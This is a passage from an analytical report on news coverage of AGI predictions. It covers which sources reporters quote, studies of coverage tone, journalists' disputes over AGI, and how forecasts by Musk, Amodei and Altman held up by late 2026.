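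If CARMA calculated the 2025 figure in the same way, 43% is the chief executives' share of all appearances by people in the listed groups, and the calculation excludes articles that feature none of them. For a rough estimate of how many articles that excludes, if chief executives featured in 1,300 of the 12,000 articles, and each article counted once for each group in it, the total for all groups would be about 3,000 appearances. At least about three-quarters of the articles would then have featured nobody from any of the groups.

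Chief executives' share of commentator voices was 43% in 2025 and 30% in 2026, but the two figures may not be comparable. CARMA's summary of the 2025 results gives no separate figure for other senior executives. If the company counted them with chief executives that year, the combined share rose from 43% to 55%. If it left them out, adding them in 2026 would have lowered every other group's share even if coverage hadn't changed. The number of markets also grew from 37 to 45. Sanchis's summary gives chief executives "almost half" of commentator voices, which matches neither 30% nor 55% and may be left over from the year before.

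The figures for individual leaders have a similar limitation. In the first half of 2026, Musk had 30%, Altman 28%, Amodei 17% and Hassabis 3%. The shares of the ten leaders on the list add up to 100%, so Musk's 30% appears to be his share of the attention paid to those ten people, not the share of AI articles that mentioned him. His 12% in 2018 was a share of British articles, so it can't be compared directly with his 27% in 2025 and 30% in 2026.

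A leader can have a large share of coverage without their forecasts getting much attention. Sanchis attributes Amodei's rise mainly to Anthropic's disputes with the US government over export controls and military AI. Musk was in the news because xAI merged with SpaceX and because regulators were investigating Grok, xAI's chatbot. Hassabis had only 3%, yet one interview in October 2026 put his AGI forecast in the Indian and Chinese press.

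### Academics with company ties

To find out which academics get into the news, the Reuters Institute team used Google Scholar to identify the 150 most cited AI specialists with academic email addresses in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. They then searched 34 British and 80 American outlets for each name, in articles published from September 1980 to September 2019.

The 49 scholars with an industry affiliation made up 16% of the sample but received 64.8% of the news mentions and 18.3% of the academic citations. After controlling for citations, field, gender and career length, the researchers estimated that an industry affiliation was associated with about 35 times as many mentions in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States. They warn that these multiples are very uncertain. They found no significant relationship between a scholar's academic citations and news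 mentions.

The ten most mentioned scholars received 77% of the British mentions and 70% of the American ones, while more than half the scholars in each country received none. The scholars whom newspapers never mentioned accounted for over half of the academic citations in the sample, so they were not minor figures.

Technology companies have been hiring well-known researchers, sometimes part-time. The Reuters Institute team point out that fame may come before the job offer, so this does not show that a company job makes an academic famous. One British journalist complained that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind". Whichever comes first, a reporter who calls a well-known professor has a good chance of reaching someone with a company connection, and readers will only know about it if the reporter mentions it.

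People who don't work for a company can still have a stake in AI. Vicsek and colleagues noticed that university researchers often appeared in the news to describe systems they were building themselves, so they recorded both who employed each article's sources and whether those sources had a stake in the product. Dandurand and colleagues regard Canada's leading AI scientists as spokespeople for a network of public funders, universities and companies, all of which benefit when people expect a lot from AI. Their main example is Bengio, who founded the Mila research institute in Montreal. Only a few politicians and technology leaders, such as Musk and Zuckerberg, appeared in Canadian AI stories more often than Bengio and the country's other prominent AI scientists.

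Bengio's case also shows how hard it is to sort sources into supporters and critics. Dandurand and colleagues counted him among the advocates of AI and named Hawking, with 71 mentions, as the most cited critic. In 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development and warned that AI could destabilise democracy. The team did not treat this as a change of sides because, in their view, the letter still drew attention to what AI might become and away from present harms such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers. A researcher who defined a critic as someone who thinks AI is dangerous would classify Bengio as one, and would find more critics in any sample from after 2023.

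How an article describes its sources also matters. Barakat noticed that The New York Times called people from commercial technology companies "AI experts" but introduced a professor from the University of California, Berkeley, as an "outside expert". She argues that "outside" makes the company insider look like the real authority. She may be right, and in a story about AGI the word could make a professor's doubts seem less well informed than an executive's confidence. But readers also learn from it that the professor doesn't work for the company, which they need to know. An editor could solve the problem by giving everyone's affiliation, including the insider's.

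### Why reporters return to company sources

Journalists return to the same sources largely because they lack time. British technology journalists told the Reuters Institute researchers that they go back to people who have already given them quick, usable quotes. Finding a new source takes longer, and that person may not say anything quotable. One said that broadcasters in particular find a good talker and "stick to them for maybe too long". Several who worked for tabloids or online outlets also had to meet traffic targets, which discouraged them from trying unfamiliar subjects.

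Companies make reporting on AI easier by sending journalists press releases. One journalist estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Some of the journalists interviewed strongly denied writing stories from press releases, but others did so regularly. Many university press offices can't match what a large company spends on publicity, and an independent forecaster may have no press office.

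Other reporters can reuse a published quotation without calling anyone. A tabloid reporter described rewriting material that someone else gathered as "basically bridging the line with stealing". Reuse gives people already in the news a further advantage, because each interview can supply several more articles. Podcasts probably add to this advantage. Sanchis found that they had become an increasingly important platform for executives, and a long recorded conversation provides many remarks that a newsroom can turn into stories at almost no cost. Altman's comments about AGI and the singularity in the summer of 2026 reached the press this way.

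The best argument for quoting people from AI companies is their access to the technology. One of the Canadian journalists asked who could be better to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it". That is right for some questions. In August 2026, for example, nobody outside OpenAI could say much about an internal system that Altman expected to have by December. But the argument is weaker when the question is how soon AGI will affect employment, or what a government should do about it, because building models does not make someone an expert on labour markets or law.

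The interviews also suggest that journalists made little use of the technical knowledge they had supposedly chosen these sources for. Dandurand and colleagues found that AI experts in the Canadian press rarely discussed how the technology worked, because journalists thought it too complicated for their readers. Instead, the experts talked about the future, with "little to no accountability" if their predictions failed. Reporters have good reason to ask an engineer how a model works, but an engineer has a much smaller advantage over other people in predicting the next ten years.

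Newsrooms can change these habits without much effort. One British outlet had begun recording the gender of the people in its articles after noticing that its reporters kept returning to the same sources. An editor could record affiliations too, and would learn within a few months how often the outlet had run an executive's forecast without an outside view. The Reuters Institute team add that even calling different people within the same company would help. This could be useful for AGI dates, because an executive's colleagues do not always share his estimate or his definition of AGI.

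### Forecasters and sceptics

When Amodei was saying in early 2025 that AGI could come as early as 2026, reporters had sources besides other executives and a few well-known critics. For example, AFP's March story cited a survey of 475 people, most of them researchers, in which most respondents doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI. Models have improved so much since then that the same people might well answer differently today.

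Reporters could use the survey to show how common a doubt was among specialists, which they could not do by quoting a single professor. But the survey did not give them an alternative to the dates that executives predicted for AGI.

Reporters could have gotten AGI dates from independent forecasters. People on public forecasting sites such as Metaculus estimate when an event will happen, and each question has written conditions for what counts. These forecasts therefore include a probability and a definition, which executives' remarks usually lack. Reporters can also check the estimate again months later and tell readers how far it has moved.

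Forecasters and sceptics do different jobs, though journalists sometimes treat them as interchangeable outside voices. A sceptic such as Marcus explains why he thinks an executive is wrong, while a forecaster estimates how likely something is by a certain date. The forecaster may expect it later than the executive does, at about the same time or even earlier. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance that AI will be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027, as Musk claims, disagrees both with Musk and with anyone who calls it impossible. A story that quotes only Musk and a sceptic leaves out that position, although a 30% chance of something so important would be high enough for a government to take seriously.

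Independent forecasters are not necessarily more accurate than AI company leaders. In Todd's scoring of recent predictions, superforecasters underestimated progress by more than company leaders overestimated it. Independent forecasters are still worth quoting because they usually give a specific number and don't own shares in an AI company.

The published source shares don't show how often reporters quote independent forecasters, because neither CARMA's eight groups nor those that Vicsek and colleagues report include a category for them. A forecaster at a university would count as an academic, and one at a think tank would fall under CARMA's 3% for NGOs and think tanks.

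The categories also record where people work, which doesn't reliably show what they think about AGI. A coder working on AFP's story would have put LeCun, then at Meta, in the same industry category as Amodei, although the two disagreed. An article that quoted only them would count as 100% industry but still give readers opposing views on when AGI will arrive. The 475 people surveyed would not count, because a tally of sources includes only named people and AFP reported their opinion as a percentage.

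## Whether the press is too credulous or too dismissive

Counts of sources can't show whether AI coverage is credulous, because a reporter who quotes mostly company sources can still doubt what they say. Nielsen, who worked on the British studies, wrote *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* as director of the Reuters Institute. He argues that reporters tend to follow the industry's lead and often take its claims at face value, including claims about what AI might do in the future.

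Many people in the industry believe the opposite. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton called media coverage of AI "sensationalised crap", and technologists have privately complained to Nielsen that reporters are obsessed with "killer robots". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, has documented what she calls an "AI panic", in which stories about human extinction divert attention from present problems such as discrimination. Nielsen accepts that such stories exist but thinks they are outnumbered. Researchers in Canada found "very few critical voices" in established news outlets. A review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues found that most reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". CARMA similarly rated 57% of AI coverage as positive.

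Most of the research Nielsen cites predates the boom in generative AI. He acknowledges that early work on British headlines about generative AI found that they alternated between promise and warnings of "imminent and systemic dangers". To show that reporters took claims at face value, a researcher would also have to compare the claims with what people could have known at the time.

### How negative AI coverage is

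*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), the largest recent study of tone, seems at first to contradict Nielsen. Piper and Pearman searched 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East for articles from January 2022 to September 2024 that mentioned AI. The search returned 48,201 results, some of them irrelevant, such as articles about Air India. To filter these out, they used the language model GPT-4o to list each article's three central topics and kept the 8,924 articles where AI was one of them. For comparison, they also took 1,000 of the rejected articles from each region.

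Piper and Pearman used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to state the moral of each article in one sentence, reduce it to a few keywords and rate the tone as positive, neutral or negative. They wrote eight versions of the instructions and picked one at random for each article, so that the results wouldn't depend on one wording. They counted a moral as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 words, such as "risk", "privacy" and "accountability".

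The table gives the estimated probability that an article was negative, after allowing for differences between the two models and the eight sets of instructions.

| Region | Articles about AI | Comparison articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 12.8% to 14.7% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

North American articles about AI were more than twice as likely to be negative as those elsewhere, but the North American comparison articles were even more negative. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American AI coverage than in the other regions. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap fell to 5.0 points, and it stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points whichever outlet they left out. After the adjustment, North American coverage was still more cautionary than Chinese and Indian coverage but did not differ measurably from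 Middle Eastern coverage.

They conclude that North American caution about AI largely reflects a press that is gloomier about most things. They may be right, but the comparison articles are weak support. The only tone-rating instructions they print are to rate how the story portrays AI, which makes little sense for an article on another subject. If a report on a murder trial mentions that the court used AI to transcribe testimony, a language model could rate the transcription or the murder, so it is unclear what the 40.8% measures.

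The drop from 15.1 to 5.0 points can also be interpreted in more than one way. An article that warns about AI will usually be negative about AI, so adjusting for tone removes some of the caution that the researchers wanted to explain. The drop shows that negative tone and warnings tend to occur together, but not that a gloomy press culture produces the warnings. Piper and Pearman acknowledge that their data do not establish causes.

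The language models are another source of error. Human reviewers checked the keywords for 100 articles and found 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. However, the two models' rankings of the most common keywords agreed only weakly or moderately. The researchers report no similar human check of the tone ratings. Their list of cautionary words also includes "security" and "trust", so an article praising a company's secure software could count as cautionary.

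Even if every rating is correct, about two-thirds of the North American articles on AI were neutral or positive, which is fairly consistent with Nielsen's claim that critical coverage does not dominate.

### What changed after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. Software labelled each sentence that mentioned AI with the kinds of situation it described. For example, the word "warning" marks a situation in which somebody warns somebody else.

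The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people then read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific worries such as fraud and exam cheating. Vague threats from AI also roughly doubled as a share of the sentences.

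Over the same months, sentences about AI increasingly included statements and references to people in charge, mainly executives, heads of government and lawmakers. Ryazanov and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT, as a commercial product, worsened industry's dominance of the debate, although they did not count who was speaking. If they are right, coverage became more alarmed and more dependent on industry at the same time.

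Only about 1.9% of the articles mentioned AGI, both before and after the release. Because AI coverage grew so much overall, the number of these articles rose from 15 in the first six months to 100 in the second. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about coverage of fraud and chatbots, but very little about how reporters treated predictions of AGI.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because AI coverage can be mostly positive or neutral and still be more alarmed than it was in 2022 and more negative in Toronto than in Delhi. They don't show whether reporters believe the dates executives predict for AGI.

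### Why an alarmed story can still be credulous

Suppose an executive says that AGI will arrive by December. One reporter writes that it will cure diseases, and another writes that it will put millions out of work. A researcher coding for tone would give the two stories opposite scores, although both reporters accepted the forecast. Neither Piper and Pearman nor Ryazanov's team recorded whether an article accepted a forecast.

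Headlines about AGI predictions can be negative or calm in tone, and can accept or doubt the predictions. All four combinations occur. Roose (2025), in *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, wrote in The New York Times that one or more companies would claim to have created AGI very soon, "probably in 2026 or 2027". Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, is also negative about AI but thinks most predictions by people in the industry have been wrong. Wallace-Wells (2025), in *We're already living in the post-A.I. future*, calmly suggested that AI might change the world but probably wouldn't remake it. Latent Space's headline about Altman's August forecast was equally calm but presented his date as settled.

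| Tone | Accepts that AGI is near | Doubts the industry's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed or critical | Roose: "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready" | Ball: "Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems" |
| Calm or favourable | Latent Space: "OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026" | Wallace-Wells: "We're already living in the post-A.I. future" |

A measure of negativity would group Roose and Ball together, though they disagree about almost everything that matters for a forecast. Coding from headlines alone would add more mistakes. Wallace-Wells's headline, for instance, sounds as if AI has already transformed everything. *The death of humanity* is the title of an October Fortune commentary (Messer, 2026), but its summary begins "It is not coming" and goes on to promise "the most magical age in human history".

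Several media critics consider alarmed coverage of AI credulous. In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic because he feared that AI would wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI would kill everyone at 10%. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) complains that journalists repeated such round numbers and seldom asked for evidence. Bode (2026) accuses the industry of persuading the press to "hyperventilate" over doomsday claims in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*. In *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, the French critic Prévost (2026) says he thinks the panic delights the industry.

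These critics give examples but no counts, and a researcher who resigns over a danger seems unlikely to be promoting the company. But if the critics are right that frightening stories can also promote a company, then the rise in danger language after ChatGPT is not evidence against Nielsen. Reporters who once accepted claims that AI would transform business may have started accepting claims that it would destroy the world.

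### The dispute among journalists

The argument over AGI became public in March 2025, when several well-known American journalists told colleagues and readers to prepare for the technology. Ezra Klein introduced *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an episode of his New York Times podcast, by saying that people in AI labs and former White House officials kept telling him AGI would arrive in a couple of years, during President Trump's term. His guest was Ben Buchanan, the former top AI adviser in the Biden White House. Klein wanted to interview him partly because he had no connection to an AI lab.

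However, Buchanan had contacted Klein, and according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, he had been trying to convince journalists and policymakers to take AGI more seriously. Buchanan was an outside source with no company to promote, but he already advocated the view Klein was presenting.

Hashim had made a similar case in *The media reckons with AGI*, a prediction for 2025 published by Nieman Lab, which covers the future of journalism. He compares AGI with climate change. The NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about global warming in 1988, and journalists then spent decades giving both sides of a question that scientists had largely settled. Hashim fears they will repeat the mistake if they dismiss AGI as a marketing stunt. He points out that people at AI companies sincerely expect to build it, and that independent scientists such as Bengio and Hinton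 also think it could come soon.

The comparison is useful as a warning about delay, but it assumes a consensus that doesn't exist about AGI. Hansen and his colleagues could measure temperatures, and they weren't selling what they warned about. Hashim concedes that the people predicting AGI could be wrong, but his argument requires only a serious possibility of AGI, which is much easier to defend than a predicted date.

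Max Read, a journalist and technology critic, objected to the whole approach because "AGI" could mean a godlike machine, a particularly good chatbot or the automation of office work, so readers couldn't tell what Klein's sources were predicting. He also distrusted those sources, writing in *the ai backlash backlash* that insiders had been whispering about AGI for years and had lost their credibility on timing. When Roose's column appeared a week later, Read replied under the heading "I am not feeling the A.G.I."

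His most interesting objection is that a date for AGI, even an accurate one, turns a long, uneven process into a single event. He thinks people then wait anxiously for that event and give less attention to decisions that employers and governments are already making. In *Q&A* (2025), an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, he said that journalists who announce that AGI is coming "become part of the industry". He added that they could stop using the term "AGI" without pretending that AI doesn't work.

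Hanna and Bender argue that taking AGI seriously encourages people to believe that a program good at predicting words can also do science by itself or fill gaps in social services. Their examples include Governor Gavin Newsom's suggestion that AI could help solve traffic and homelessness in California, and former Google chief Eric Schmidt's view that AGI will solve climate change, so no one needs to worry about emissions from AI systems.

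Marcus, who thinks AGI will matter a great deal when it arrives, raised a third objection. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, he complained that Klein and Buchanan discussed policy for about an hour on the assumption that AGI was imminent and never considered that it might not be. They left out reports that OpenAI's next big model was late and disappointing, the poor reviews of some recent systems, and the industry's long history of overpromising. Marcus put the chance of AGI within two to three years at "almost zero".

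Much of this dispute is about how far to trust insiders. Hashim establishes that many of them sincerely believe their predictions, and Read establishes that some of them profit from that belief, but neither finding shows whether the predicted dates are right.

There is less evidence that the press is too dismissive than that it is too credulous. Hashim writes that most journalists respond to AGI with "an eyeroll and a scoff", but this is an impression. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) gives examples of left-wing publications that mock or ignore the technology, which may well be typical of that part of the press. But Read pointed out that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest American newspapers were believers, and that people who complained about sceptics often struggled to name one. Nobody in the dispute had counted the articles that dismiss AGI.

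### How the arguments look at the end of 2026

Sceptics of AI's progress have fared badly since March 2025, when Read wrote that evidence of a slowdown was growing. But by February 2026, Read's *A.I.'s pandemic moment* said that AI had advanced "by basically any metric" and described how Anthropic's Claude Code had built him a useful program, although he had no real coding ability. Marcus had thought AI was a "long, long, long way" from matching the originality of top scientists. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

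That result also weakens Hanna and Bender's description of programs as proficient at one thing. It doesn't support Newsom's suggestion about homelessness, a problem that depends much more on housing, money and local politics than on mathematical ability. Hanna and Bender's warning about using AGI as an excuse to neglect such problems is as reasonable now as it was in 2025.

It is too early to judge Marcus's forecast. His two to three years from March 2025 end between March 2027 and March 2028, and Klein's window, Trump's term, runs until January 2029. Readers who had relied on Marcus's reasons would have been surprised by 2026, but he could still be right about AGI, particularly under the definition he accepted from Buchanan, which is a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can.

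Roose's prediction has held up best. Brockman's "AGI era" remarks in September 2026 started an argument about the definition, much as Roose expected. But Roose predicted what companies would *claim*, and a company can make such a prediction come true just by making the claim. His view that the arguments over definitions "mostly won't matter" looks doubtful, because Brockman's version of AGI and Hassabis's are years apart.

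Read's complaint about the word has therefore held up better than his view of the technology, but one of his supporting arguments no longer applies. In 2025 he warned that loose talk of AGI helped Altman because OpenAI could leave its deal with Microsoft by declaring that it had achieved AGI. According to Brockman, OpenAI can no longer do this. Read also noticed in February 2026 that people were using the term AGI less often, even though it described the technology better than before. Six months later, Altman gave Time a predicted date for AGI.

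A newsroom that had followed Klein's and Hashim's advice would have prepared its readers better for what AI could do in 2026, but it would not have learned from them how to judge whether a predicted date for AGI was sound.

### What each side wants reporters to do

Some of the advice conflicts. Read wants journalists to stop using "AGI", while Hashim wants them to examine what a world with AGI could look like. Julia Angwin, who founded the investigative site Proof News, does not want them to write about the future. In Loewinger's 2024 radio report, *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, she said a journalist's role is to "assess the present and the recent past".

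Angwin's examples show the value of checking. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. A researcher at MIT later put it at the 48th percentile, because OpenAI's comparison group included many people who had already failed. The start-up Cognition released videos of Devin, its "AI software engineer", and reporters treated the videos as proof that it worked. Carl Brown, a programmer, repeated one of the tasks in 36 minutes, while the timestamps in the video showed that Devin had taken more than six hours.

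Angwin says a writer at WIRED replied that she would be proved wrong because the technology would improve. It did, and within two years Read was letting an AI agent write his software, but Angwin was still right about Devin in 2024. Her rule works well for products but poorly for forecasts, because a reporter who covers only the present would have to ignore Altman's prediction or repeat it unexamined, as "CEO said a thing" stories do.

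Most of the other recommendations are compatible. *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us* (Jarvis, 2026) argues that executives use words such as "safety" and "future" differently from the public, and translates them. The translations are hostile, but a reporter can use the same method to explain neutrally what a speaker means. Timnit Gebru, whom Nielsen quotes, criticises news organisations for hyping AI without checking their own archives from decades ago. Marcus wanted Klein to include contrary evidence, and an independent forecaster's probability would be a concise way to do so.

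Altman's August 2026 forecast shows what each practice would add to a story.

| Practice | Recommended by | What a story on Altman's forecast could include |
|---|---|---|
| State the definition | CJR's interview with Read; Jarvis | He meant an internal system that he himself would call AGI |
| State the speaker's interest | CJR's interview with Read; Hanna and Bender | OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027 |
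| Check the record | Marcus; Gebru, quoted by Nielsen | In January 2025 he said AGI would "probably" come during Trump's term |
| Give contrary evidence or an outside estimate | Marcus, for contrary evidence | A forecaster's probability for the same event by the same date |
| Test the product | Angwin, in Loewinger's report | Nothing yet, because outsiders could not use the system |
| Examine the consequences | Hashim | What OpenAI would do with such a system before releasing it |

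A reporter can follow the first four without deciding whether Altman is right, which makes them more practical than an instruction to be sceptical or to take AGI seriously. They also meet Hashim's objection to treating AGI as a marketing stunt, as long as the reporter presents the share sale as a fact about the speaker and not as the explanation for what he said.

Journalists have interests too. Roose has written a book called *The AGI Chronicles*. Hashim was working for Tarbell, which funds AI reporting, when he wrote an article urging newsrooms to expand their AI coverage, and he mentioned Tarbell's grants in it. Newsrooms that ask executives to disclose a stake could ask the same of their columnists.

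Nobody on either side cites a test of these practices on readers, although researchers have run experiments on how people respond to AI news. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give one group a story with only Altman's date and other groups the same story with a definition, his financial interest, his earlier forecasts or an outside probability added. They could then ask everyone what Altman had predicted, how likely they thought it was and whether the government should act. A definition might help readers understand the forecast without changing how much they believe it. A sentence about the share sale might make them distrust Altman so much that they ignore a warning they ought to hear, as Hashim fears.

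## What happens when the forecast date arrives

An executive's old forecasts help readers judge a new one only if somebody checks how they turned out. By December 2026, the dates given in four well-known forecasts had arrived.

| Forecast | Due | On that date | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | Missed | Arguable, because Musk never explained "smarter" |
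| Amodei, August 2023: AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2025 to August 2026 | Roughly met | Met |
| Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Impossible to grade; true of some programming, not of most work | Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more |
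| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed for software in general, disputed for Anthropic's own | AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories |

All four executives were right about the direction of progress. AI has become far better at conversation, programming and long tasks since each of them spoke. But people plan around dates, and a university that had redesigned its computing degree for September 2025 would have been at least a year early.

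### Musk's forecast for the end of 2025

Musk made his forecast on April 8, 2024, in a live interview on X with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quoted his guess that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". The headline didn't say this was a guess, omitted "probably" and changed "any one human" to "humans", which could mean all of them. HeraldLIVE (2024), a South African news site, reported a looser version from the same interview. Asked about AGI, Musk equated it with AI smarter than the smartest human and said "probably next year, within two years". That would extend the deadline to April 2026.

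In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus offered to bet against Musk's forecast, and investor Damion Hankejh raised the stake to $10 million. Musk didn't respond. A bet would have required the two sides to agree on what "smarter" meant.

Musk's own later forecast is the best evidence that he missed his date. At Davos on January 22, 2026, he said "we might have AI that is smarter than any human" by the end of that year, and "no later than next year", which suggests he did not think it existed yet. His interviewer, Larry Fink, heads the investment company BlackRock and co-chairs the World Economic Forum, which runs the meeting. According to the Forum's transcript, Fink did not bring up the date that had passed three weeks earlier. He said time was short and that he wanted to "humanize" Musk, whom he later called a great friend.

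In *Elon Musk predicts robot-majority future in first Davos appearance*, Brezar (2026) reported the new date for Euronews but left out Musk's "might", the extra year he had allowed and his missed forecast. NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* called the prediction a "bombshell", although Musk had said much the same about the previous year.

Other outlets recalled Musk's earlier predictions. Mashable had already listed AGI among the things Musk promised for 2025 that never came, according to Boing Boing's *Mashable reviews Elon Musk’s unfulfilled 2025 promises*. Quartz reported his Davos remarks on self-driving cars alongside his 2019 promise of more than a million robotaxis "next year for sure". When Musk announced in March 2026 that Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI, Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will ‘make AGI’ after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026)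 mentioned both his 2025 date for AGI and the 2026 date that replaced it.

On August 31, 2026, Musk wrote that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus called this the old prediction with the date quietly pushed back two years. The new deadline is 24 months later than the first, but about 29 months had passed between the forecasts, so Musk thought the event was 16 months away, down from 21 in April 2024. If he kept postponing at that rate, the deadline would arrive in about 2034, though two forecasts are too few to establish a rate. He had already given the end of 2027 as his outer limit at Davos.

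Musk's longer forecast fits Marcus's complaint better. In April 2024 he thought AI would probably exceed all humans combined in five years, which meant 2029. At Davos he said 2030 or 2031. In July 2026 he told The Economist it would take around five years, which meant 2031. Over those 27 months, the predicted date moved later by about the same amount, though he also changed the measure slightly, from the total amount of "sentient compute" to intelligence.

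Musk delayed his shorter forecast and also changed its substance, making it harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. The AI he predicted in 2024 would be smarter than any one person, but it could still be worse than the best tax lawyer at tax law and the best translator at translation. The AI in his 2026 forecast would do anything digital at a superhuman level, so it would have to beat every specialist who works on a screen. But the 2026 forecast leaves out plumbing, surgery and all other work that involves "shaping atoms", which Musk did not exclude in 2024.

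The first reports may already have made Musk's forecast harder to check. Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, opened its story by saying AI would "match or exceed" human capability in nearly every category of digital work. That is a much lower standard than superhuman performance at everything. In January 2028, a reader who judges the forecast by Musk's post could reach the opposite conclusion from one who judges it by the newspaper's first sentence.

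### Amodei's two or three years

In August 2023 Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, asked Amodei when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold. A model that seemed "basically like a generally well-educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour or so "could happen in two or three years", he said. He thought the main thing that might prevent it was a deliberate slowdown for safety reasons by his company, the industry or governments.

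In March 2025, Marcus quoted this passage in *Hype, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him* as a claim that AGI would arrive in two to three years. He complained that Patel had not challenged it, and that Amodei had since begun to talk about 2026 and 2027 while the press helped everyone forget his earlier forecast. Roose and his co-host Casey Newton did not mention the 2023 forecast when they interviewed Amodei on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork.

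Marcus was right that neither interview tested Amodei's record, but he chose a poor forecast as his example. It was for sometime between August 2025 and August 2026, and Marcus wrote five months before that period began. Amodei had also described something weaker than AGI. A person can seem well educated for an hour without showing that they can learn a new job, keep at it for a month or remember what they were told a week earlier.

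When Amodei came back to the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Patel returned to the forecast. He asked what had changed since their conversation three years earlier, and judged the prediction about an hour's conversation basically accurate. Amodei said that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is small for a forecast about 2040, but it is most of the length of a two-to-three-year forecast. Amodei also said that AGI had not arrived.

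The 2023 forecast is too vague to grade more precisely than "roughly met". Amodei did not say who would hold the conversation, what it would be about or whether the person would be trying to expose the model's weaknesses. A retired teacher chatting about history and a researcher who knows how to confuse a language model could have talked to the same system in 2025 and reached opposite conclusions about whether it met the forecast.

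### Altman's agents

Altman wrote in a January 2025 blog post that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially affect what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025) quoted the sentence in full. NDTV also quoted it, but wrote in the first sentence of its article that Altman predicted agents "will" join the workforce.

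Altman's wording makes the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong. "May" allows for the event not happening, and "first" could refer to a single agent at a single firm. Economists could test the predicted change in companies' output, but Altman did not say how many companies he meant or how large a change would be material.

In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, written for The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport concluded that agents had failed to live up to their hype. He granted that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become impressively good at programming jobs with many steps, but he found no equivalent for other kinds of work. Salesforce's chief executive had gone much further than Altman and promised a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. By Newport's account, agents fell short of that promise too.

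The verdict on Altman's own sentence is less clear. Programmers are part of the workforce, and agents were doing some of their work in 2025, but a reader who took "the workforce" to mean offices in general would say he was wrong. Agents have since become capable of much longer tasks, so people who dismissed the idea altogether in January 2026 were wrong about where the technology was going, even though 2025 had disappointed them.

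### Amodei's 90% of code

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and "essentially all of the code" within a year. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

Although this forecast includes a number, it is harder to grade than it seems because Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. The percentage would differ for Anthropic's own programmers, all professional programmers and everyone who writes software. The unit of measurement matters too. If an AI writes 900 lines of a program and an engineer writes the other 100, the AI has written 90% of the code, but the engineer may still have spent the week deciding what the program should do and finding the AI's mistakes.

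Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, an anonymous blog, recounts that the technology site Futurism marked the six-month deadline for Amodei's prediction with a headline about it, and that the prediction had not come true. According to the blog, when someone pressed Amodei, he first said that the prediction was true within Anthropic and then that it was true of many teams there. The blog's dates are unreliable (an edition labelled October 2025 is described as coming 13 months after March 2025), so its account of that exchange needs some caution. If the account is accurate, Amodei chose which group the prediction applied to after seeing the result.

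Marcus had attacked the forecast within days. He pointed to Anthropic's many job listings for software engineers and asked why a company that expected AI to write nearly all code needed so many of them. Marcus thought the Hard Fork hosts had let Amodei's claim pass, and this would have been a good question for them to ask him. But the listings don't refute the forecast. A company may want more engineers because each can now direct several AI systems, and someone still has to check the result.

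By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Amodei was right about the change there but expected it too early. His forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 was wrong for software as a whole.

### Marcus's charge against the press

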